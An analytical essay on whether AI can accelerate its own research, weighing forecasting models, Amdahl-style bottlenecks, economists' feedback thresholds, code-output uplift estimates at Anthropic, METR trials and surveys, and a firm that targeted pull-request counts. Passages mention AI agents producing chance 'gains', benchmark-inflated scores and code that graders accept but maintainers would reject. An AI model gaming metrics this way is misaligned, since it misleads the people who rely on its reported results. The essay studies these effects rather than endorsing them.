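Lambert considers the limits of parallel work the biggest obstacle to rapid improvement. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but few people get more value from 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so the judgment of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments become the final limits. In a forecasting model, this is a loss that grows with the number of agents until adding more achieves almost nothing.

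Naam agrees, and he shows in a follow-up how much the assumption matters. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labor makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With 100 times the labor, the first assumption gives 100 times the output and the second about 570 times. If output grew only with the square root of labor, the same increase would give 10 times the output. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams of agents points to even weaker growth, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same fixed gain or less.

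But his evidence is about whether more agents can solve harder problems. He accepts that they can solve many problems faster, and that output can grow in proportion to the number of agents when the jobs are independent. A lot of AI research consists of separate searches for small gains, which a company can divide among agents if it has the compute to run their experiments. These searches also produce results that look like gains only by chance, so the number of false gains could grow with the number of agents.

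Agents may also get better at working together. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, and in September it announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* (October 2026) describes this as a possible new way to turn compute into performance, at least up to a point. Lambert wrote before these results, which make human task-setting look like a less permanent limit than he suggested, though we can't tell from them how much better 10,000 agents did than 1,000 would have.

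### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Critics of AI 2027 often appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much a partial speedup can achieve. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work (p = 0.8), the speedup approaches but never reaches 5 as AI's speed on that work (s) increases. For research to go 5 times faster with an AI that works 30 times faster, the AI would have to do about 83% of the work. The later AI 2027 milestones have multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000, which would require even an infinitely fast AI to do 96%, 99.6% and 99.95% of the work. At 2,000, people could do only one hour of the work that would otherwise take a 2,000-hour working year.

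Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* argues that even automating 80% of engineers' work would fall well short of a fivefold speedup. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, and progress also depends on compute and data, so making people five times as productive speeds up research by less than a factor of five. The article gives no alternative forecast, but its argument puts a ceiling on the speedup from any given degree of automation, and that ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the work.

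Kokotajlo and Lifland have a good reply for the early stage. They say their multiplier of 5 comes largely from using the same computers better, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. The critic recognizes this possibility too. The final speedup in the AI 2027 scenario, about 2,500, could come from choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding bugs that would have wasted half the experiments, and needing 25 times less compute for each one. The scenario needs something like all of these gains, and any one of them would be a remarkable achievement.

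The speedup in the later stages follows mostly from the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher can by definition do the whole job, including any part that would otherwise be a bottleneck, so human work no longer limits the speedup. The disagreement is then about how long it takes to build such an AI. If some kinds of judgment turn out to be harder to automate than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, each extra year of work, measured at the human-only pace, adds about ten weeks at a multiplier of 5.

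Lambert points out that people will still control the money. Company leaders decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, and he doubts they will let AI models use that much unsupervised. He expects this friction to last, but calls it minor.

### What a company can't learn in its own datacenter

Reed is skeptical about what happens after automation because, he argues, AI models become good at what they practice, and companies have nothing for them to practice on for most skills. The internet holds a huge amount of actual code, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In his view, more efficient learning wouldn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

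Reed doesn't think simulations can fill the gap either. An AI that has never had access to the real task can't tell whether a simulation of it rewards the right thing. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as which products customers will choose once they can buy them. His example of a missing dataset is one showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Researchers shut inside a datacenter could raise their scores on a test of drone design without learning whether the drones were any good.

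This Goodhart argument is mainly about what automated research delivers outside AI research. Reed himself makes an exception for coding, and he notes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. An AI company can see whether its code runs, whether a training method saves compute and whether its researchers find a new model helpful. This feedback is imperfect, since on one benchmark human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept, but it is much better than the feedback the company has for drones. Reed's argument therefore gives little reason to lower the research multiplier. It would apply to the multiplier mainly if better research came to depend on broad skills, such as an ability to learn any new job, that a company can't test without a wide range of real problems.

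Reed offers no number and calls part of his case a guess. In the AI 2027 forecast, his argument would mostly affect the last step, to artificial superintelligence, which the forecast shortens from 95 years of human-only work to about two months. If 5% of those years were real-world trials that nobody could speed up or run in parallel, the step would take nearly five years. Reed's argument therefore implies a limit on how fast broad skills can improve, which a higher research multiplier would barely raise.

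In reply to a similar objection, Lifland has said that large coding projects require judgment, such as noticing when an approach isn't working, and that AI will carry this judgment over to other jobs. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) explains that other optimists expect automated researchers to invent a learning method as efficient as a person's, which would need only a little real-world data to confirm that it works. Reed answers that nobody could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. That seems too strong, because a company could hold back some unfamiliar tasks and test how quickly the AI learns them. But he is right that success on those tasks wouldn't guarantee success at running a business.

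A simpler reply is that AI companies aren't isolated, because they already sell their models to customers, whose complaints, purchases and data show which skills are real. This feedback weakens Reed's argument considerably if takeoff lasts for years, but less under the fastest forecasts, because it arrives only as fast as people use the product. Second Thoughts cites Waymo, whose self-driving car project goes back 20 years. When the company rented a parking lot in San Francisco for its idle cars, the cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night, which apparently nobody had foreseen. A two-month step to superintelligence would leave little time to discover such problems.

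## The economists' view: the loop must clear a threshold, and progress may stay narrow

Naam's claim that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak depends on how strong it would have to be. In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists expressed that threshold as a product of three quantities that AI companies could measure. They roughly estimate that the current loop is below the threshold by a factor of only about two, and they think it is getting stronger. They also think AI will probably speed up work on its own algorithms before it speeds up much else.

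### What has to multiply to more than 1

The economists start from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, in which the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers and the stock of past discoveries. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a 1% larger stock of discoveries raises the rate of discovery by much less than 1%. Steady growth in those industries has therefore taken more and more research.

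AI adds its feedback loop to this model. One factor in the strength of the loop is the return to research, which is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises if research effort goes up by 1% and stays there. The harder it gets to find new ideas, the lower this return. The other factors are how strongly research effort responds to AI capability and how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if:

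return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Suppose the product is 0.5 and someone makes training 10% more efficient. The resulting AI is better at research and finds about another 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The gains keep shrinking and total roughly 20%, twice the original improvement. If the product were above 1, each gain would be bigger than the last.

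In this model, research effort combines human labor, AI labor and compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that all three face the same diminishing returns, which lets them use the record of human research to predict the results of AI research. Most Goodhart friction would enter the model through the measure of AI labor, because a forecaster who thinks AI produces more false gains than people do would have to count its labor as less effort.

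Inflated benchmark scores distort the forecast only if someone measures one factor before the inflation and another after it. Otherwise, the unit of capability cancels out. If companies trained so hard on benchmarks that every better algorithm added twice as many points, each point would be worth half as much research, and the product of the two would stay the same.

### Fifteen percent per point

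Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take the efficiency figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated a gain of about threefold a year. Staff and computing hardware have also grown about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they look at how ECI scores rise with training compute and assume that a gain in efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. Each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points, which is a factor of 6.5 in their units.

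For the product to exceed 1, an extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The economists compare this with what Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by April 2026 the engineers reported a fourfold uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold uplift is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087), which makes the product 0.56. Research effort would have had to grow almost 12-fold to reach the threshold.

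Even 9% is a high estimate, because human labor is only part of research effort. The paper cites an estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor also makes up a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point. The product is then 0.19, which is within Naam's range.

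Other inputs make the loop look stronger. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. That would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the requirement to about 7% per point, so the 9% would satisfy it. But the tenfold figure fits badly with the 6.5. If training compute also grew four- or fivefold a year, ECI scores would rise by about 25 points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16.

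An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend, which Cunningham and colleagues believe exists. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If AI had made Anthropic's engineers only 1.17 times as productive after the first 8 points, the last 8 would account for nearly all of the fourfold uplift and would just meet the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the company evidently finds this work more valuable than it used to.

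In the economists' model, if a company spends efficiently, the response equals the share of its research budget that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number for how much a smarter AI is worth compared with more copies of a weaker one. Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 estimates imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the threshold, a company would then have to spend at least half, and perhaps all, of its research budget on running AI. No company has published its share, and the 2023 estimates are out of date, but the large share required is a reason to doubt that the loop is about to reach the threshold.

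In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right, since defensible inputs put the loop anywhere from a fifth of the required strength to slightly above it.

The condition also assumes fixed compute, but no AI company keeps its compute fixed. More capable AI brings in money that companies can spend on chips and data. In an extended version of the model, these feedback effects count toward the same threshold, so progress could accelerate even if better algorithms alone weren't enough to sustain the acceleration. The economists left these effects out of the calibration for simplicity and because large economic effects take longer.

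### Faster algorithms without broader skills

AI only has to be good at improving algorithms to speed up algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the economy but don't feed back into it. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably cover software, mathematics, games and other work that a computer can check, while progress on messier work might stay slow.

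Whether broad capabilities would accelerate too depends on how the strength of their response to algorithmic efficiency changes as that efficiency grows, a quantity called a superelasticity. If it is negative, each further gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities less than the one before.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 15% faster but weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 19%. Algorithmic progress would keep accelerating, but broad capabilities would grow about 7% more slowly after each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93).

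This is close to Reed's argument, in a testable form. The economists' best guess is that the superelasticity for overall capability is near zero, because ECI scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But the index is a poor guide to the broad capabilities Reed has in mind, because its tasks are mostly checkable.

A narrow acceleration would produce algorithms that really are better, so it wouldn't be Goodhart friction. But it would mislead anyone who used coding and mathematics scores to predict AI's effects on everything else. It might not stay narrow for long. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an AI trying only to raise benchmark scores could discover how to make models learn from far less data, which would help with almost any task.

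### Growth spurts

Progress can be uneven within AI research too. Training a model involves many algorithms, and AI will help to improve some of them more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case with two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If both processes use the same amount of compute at first and AI improves only the second, a tenfold improvement in A2 raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and even an infinite improvement would only double it. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of researchers' time. At the start, a 1% gain in A2 raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold improvement the same gain adds only 0.09%. A loop that was strong enough to accelerate at the start would stall unless AI began to improve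 the other process too.

Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. A kernel, a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip, can't run faster than the hardware allows. If it runs at 50% efficiency today, research can at most double its speed.

These limits are especially important if, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, AI helps most where checking is cheap. An agent can immediately measure how fast a new kernel runs, and can try hundreds of variations in a day. A new method for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is harder to check. METR (2026) notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it knows whether such a method works in a leading model. A company that judged its overall progress by the areas with the quickest feedback would overestimate it, even if every result were valid.

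The threshold condition describes only the present moment, so a loop can meet it during a growth spurt and fail it soon afterwards. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore examines the long run. In its model, how strongly research capacity responds to better technology eventually depends on whichever is weaker, the growth of effective compute or the rate at which AI takes over tasks that only people could do. If people always had to check the results, checking would eventually limit research however good the algorithms became.

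### Low-hanging apples

AI agents already improve some algorithms that experts have worked on for years, but they often stop making progress quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. Agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only a share λ of the apples, those on the lower branches. Let x_H and x_A be the spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. Then:

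share of apples left = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

Spending on agents reduces only the low apples, so once those are gone, more agents achieve nothing.

For example, suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and search ten times as fast as people per dollar. On an untouched tree, a dollar spent on agents then picks four times as many apples as a dollar spent on people. Once the agents have picked five-sixths of the apples they can reach, the next dollar picks the same number either way, and the company should go back to paying people. Doubling the agents' budget instead would raise their share of the whole tree from 33% to only 39%. Even though every gain was real, anyone who measured the agents early and projected a fourfold return would be badly wrong.

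Once the agents stop, people continue from a better starting point but at the same proportional rate as before. Each generation of AI therefore gives progress a one-time boost, whereas standard models predict a lasting speedup. A stronger AI model can get further and provide another boost. Cunningham and Shetty note that overall progress may still look smooth, because companies release AI models so often and human discoveries open up new work for agents.

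The agents' contributions to AI research can still add up to a self-sustaining acceleration if enough improvements lie just beyond what the agents can find now, but nobody knows how many do. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of the agents' time horizon has to lengthen the next generation's horizon by more than one doubling.

The evidence so far mostly fits the model. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-optimized algorithm by as much as a week to a month of professional work would, and that a second run would add less. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, two typical AI contributions each saved about 1% of training time, while Muon, a training method that people invented for the contest, saved 21%. In a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried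 about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that together made training 11% faster. Karpathy calls all of them real improvements, but some only changed the random seed, which sets the chance element in a training run, so luck may have played a part.

METR used the same speedrun to measure how quickly agents run out of ideas. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor, to gain each further 1% of speed. METR then had several models work alone from a recent record and compared their gains with what people would have achieved for the same money. The agents outperformed people only on budgets below a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point when METR reran them. METR estimates that the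 speedrun's maintainer would accept only about 70% of even the best models' contributions.

This is a small test of one problem, and agents might be much more useful when they work with people. The Decoder points out that METR tested older models, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that later models waste less effort on dead ends. It also compares the spending limits of a few thousand dollars with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that has gone into the contest. A newer model could do several times better and still contribute only a small part of the total.

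### Gains that appear only at scale

Past progress in algorithms may also be a poor guide to what AI could achieve on a fixed supply of computers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this gain by removing well-known improvements from a small model. The improvements they tested explained a factor of less than 10. When they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still below 100.

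Gundlach and colleagues think most of the rest came from improvements that become more valuable as compute grows. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that at the scale of 2023, the early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress they can account for.

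An AI that had to improve itself on fixed compute might therefore progress much more slowly than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the training compute available. Scale dependence also casts doubt on their factor of 6.5, which is based on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable.

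It also makes small experiments less reliable. The transformer's advantage would have looked modest in a small test, so an agent that judges ideas on small models could discard the most valuable ones. Combining separate results is risky too. The individual gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured would multiply to 21.7, but together the same changes made the model only 7.9 times more efficient. A lab that multiplied accurate individual results could therefore overstate the total gain almost threefold.

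Cunningham and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that this work shows "conclusively" that progress has favored large scales. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extrapolating the experiments' trends to much larger training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for changes in how performance scales and found that such changes had contributed little. Companies may also have found algorithms that need a lot of compute because they expected to have it. An AI with a fixed supply of compute would have a reason to look for different ones.

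### How much reaches the next model

A real improvement still has to make it into the next AI system before it can help with further research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this step explicitly. He asks how many further gains each gain produces, much as an epidemiologist asks how many people each patient infects. The answer is a reproduction number:

R = χa / σ

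Here a is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The term χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the share of the potential gain that survives evaluation and integration and reaches successor systems. Small improvements lead to larger ones when R is above 1 and fade out when it is below 1.

χ is the parameter in these models closest to a discount for Goodhart friction. Results that fail evaluation lower it, and a shortage of people to review results can lower it too. As with Forethought's r, a weak loop has little margin for such losses. If a/σ is 1.5, losing more than a third of the gains stops the amplification.

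In Burtsev's model, the longer an improvement takes to produce better research, the more slowly gains build up, but this delay doesn't change whether R is above 1. With R = 2 and a delay of six months, an early lead can double at most every six months, no matter how many researchers or chips the company adds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly concludes that AI capabilities can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Slow checking that eventually lets every real gain through would therefore limit the speed of an acceleration without preventing it, but enough false gains could prevent it.

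Companies learn from each other's work, so an industry's combined reproduction number can be above the threshold of 1 even if each company's own number is below it. But in Burtsev's main model, no single research approach can keep R above 1 forever, because σ keeps rising as the approach nears its limits. A breakthrough that opened up a new approach could start another burst of progress.

Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and their treatment of friction is optimistic. They all start with χ at 0.5 and let it rise toward 1 as AI becomes more capable. In the mildest scenario that crosses the threshold, R peaks at about 1.06, but with χ fixed at 0.5 it would have started at 0.75 and only fallen. In the fastest scenario, R would have started at 3.75 even with χ fixed at 0.5, so friction of this size wouldn't have prevented the takeoff.

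Lambert would expect χ to fall over time, since he thinks losses grow as AI systems become more complex. Burtsev accepts that human review and limited capacity for experiments could become bottlenecks as the volume of research grows, but none of his scenarios include these bottlenecks. He also says χ can't be estimated separately from the other terms using existing evidence.

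## How much of the extra output is research progress

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on engineers' self-reports to estimate how much more research a company gets out of a better AI. Anthropic has also counted its engineers' output. According to *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), they merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years before AI agents. Merging means adding code to the version that everyone at the company uses. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. How much research progress the extra code represents depends on how useful it is, how much other work research involves and how much compute is available for experiments.

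### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In a July 2026 note, METR's Thomas Kwa tries to work out researcher uplift from the code count. He divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

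β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes, pessimistically, that AI helps only with code. If code output grows eightfold and everything else stays the same, researcher uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

Amdahl's law would give a lower figure. If half the work went eight times faster and research always needed code and other work in the same proportions, the speedup would be 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.78. But then researchers would have no use for eight times as much code. Even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much of everything else, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa infers that extra code must be able to replace some of the other work. A researcher might run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.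 The inference depends on the assumption that people would produce this much code only if it was worth their time.

Kwa then varies the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. It is 0 when the inputs must be used in fixed proportions and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
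|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become far faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they now spend most of their time on it, and a smaller coding uplift explains the same output. The uplift's stability is partly a coincidence, because the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels out when code output has grown about 7.4-fold (e²). Kwa rules out elasticities below 0.5, since he doesn't believe that coding is more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time on it.

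### What the extra lines are worth

So far the calculation treats a line of code written in 2026 as worth as much as one written before AI agents. Kwa corrects this in two steps.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code in which a mistake would have serious consequences. Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on routine code, so if AI made routine code 8 times faster, it would make high-stakes code twice as fast. Counting lines gives both kinds equal weight, so much of the eightfold increase would be routine code. If routine code took up 30% of coding time before AI, researcher uplift is 2.66; at 90%, it is 2.33. By the square-root rule, the code produced is worth between 5.4 and 7.1 times as much as before, instead of 8.

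AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers added about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the model with two kinds of code then gives a researcher uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa calls the 1.83 "sketchy", and its 95% interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. In the simple Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift would be 2.56 at the low end of that interval and 1.76 at the high end.

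Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count much more than twofold. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. But he points out that researchers may stop reading code when AI produces it quickly enough, and the code could then grow longer without anyone minding.

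Some of the extra code does new work of little value. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to draw diagrams of the dependencies between their tasks and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Anthropic describes a more useful case, in which Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic had been willing to go without the fixes, so they were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

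Kwa argues that such code can't be worthless if people use their time sensibly. A task that AI makes 25 times faster is worth doing if it provides at least 4% as much value as ordinary work for each hour it would take to code by hand. But 4% is a low minimum. If half of Anthropic's code were worth a tenth as much as the rest, the eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold, the same as after the correction for wordiness. Kwa also thinks people may write code because doing it with AI is fun, in which case some of it could be worth even less than that minimum.

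Anthropic's figures for who wrote the code raise another doubt about the count. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If output per person was eight times the old level, the rest would be up to 1.6 times as much code as each person used to produce in total. It's hard to believe that people were writing more by hand than before. Anthropic says its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes automatically generated files, so the count may include a lot of code that took nobody any effort.

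Kwa concludes that researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone is probably over 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. Uplift could be higher if AI also helps with other work. Making that work 1.3 times as productive would raise an uplift estimate from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush suggests that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that perhaps half of the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, and taking the square root gives an uplift of about 1.6. He also worries about how Anthropic counts contributors, since it divides by everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. Anthropic could settle much of this by having engineers judge a random sample of its merged code. Until it does, Rush's caution seems reasonable,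 because two ordinary corrections would bring the estimate below 2.

### What researchers can do with the same compute

Researcher uplift is larger than the research progress multiplier, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Kwa uses a rule suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of research progress = (speed of labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.83 becomes a multiplier of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. The same exponent turns the other estimates into multipliers too.

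| Assumption about the code | Researcher uplift | Research progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI speeds up routine code more | 2.33–2.66 | 1.6–1.7 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| AI speeds up routine code more and is wordier | 1.84–2.08 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Rush's rough figures | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Most of the drop from 8 comes from the work that AI doesn't speed up and the compute that it doesn't add. These bottlenecks bring the figure to 1.77 even if every line of code is good. The two corrections to the code then reduce it to between 1.4 and 1.5. The fraction of the excess over 1 that remains, which is d in the discount formula, is roughly 0.5 to 0.65.

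The exponent is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well labor and experimental compute can replace each other in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI's effect on the pace of its AI progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. This doesn't contradict Kwa, since by Greenblatt's rule a doubling would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5. But Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't check how it reached that conclusion.

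The statement may also be out of date. METR's November estimate, based on the models Anthropic had finished, implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By the same rule, that speedup would require a researcher uplift of 2.6, which is close to Kwa's central estimate, although the two figures cover different periods. The agreement is encouraging, but Kwa could have made two errors that offset each other, such as overvaluing the code and ignoring help with everything else.

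### What developers say and what trials measured

Direct experiments could avoid these assumptions, but nobody has a good one for current AI. Dubach describes on his blog METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With AI they took 19% longer, with an interval from 2% to 39%, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

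That trial is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. In August 2025 METR began another trial with 57 developers and newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026).

METR considers even these results unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed much of the work for which AI was most useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away more people.

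Surveys don't have this problem, but the answers depend heavily on what the survey asks. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable AI made their work, the medians for three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times.

METR explains the difference with an example. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week using AI to make a website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. Without AI, the whole week's work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so AI seems to have made the academic 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than it would have been without AI. METR (2026) saw a similar gap in its own records, where AI cut the time seven of its technical staff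 needed for tasks done with a coding agent by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. The analyst regards these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain and thinks the true gain was substantially lower.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

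Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic tried to exclude extra, less important work by asking about projects respondents would have done anyway, but it expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. A researcher uplift of 4 would give a multiplier of 2.1 under Greenblatt's rule, which conflicts with Anthropic's statement a month later that it was well short of a doubling.

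In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier staff survey as evidence of how close its models were to automating research. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prefers surveying managers or productivity researchers to surveying the people doing the work. It also criticized the report for overlooking how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

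### A company that set a target

If people game a metric, the effect should be easiest to find at a company that publicly makes it a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies such a company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

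Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April's level of use. Other methods, which average over the whole period after adoption, give factors of 1.14 to 1.42, and some of the lower estimates aren't statistically significant.

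He and his colleagues looked for four signs that the numbers were misleading. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, but it rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The extra work wasn't mainly routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

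This is good evidence against deliberate gaming, but it doesn't show that the work was valuable. Larger pull requests rule out splitting, but wordy AI code would also make them larger. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs came from old code or the new AI-written code.

The clearest downside was in review. The company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to about 21%. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, but the number with such a comment rose by only about an eighth (2.09 × 21/39 = 1.13).

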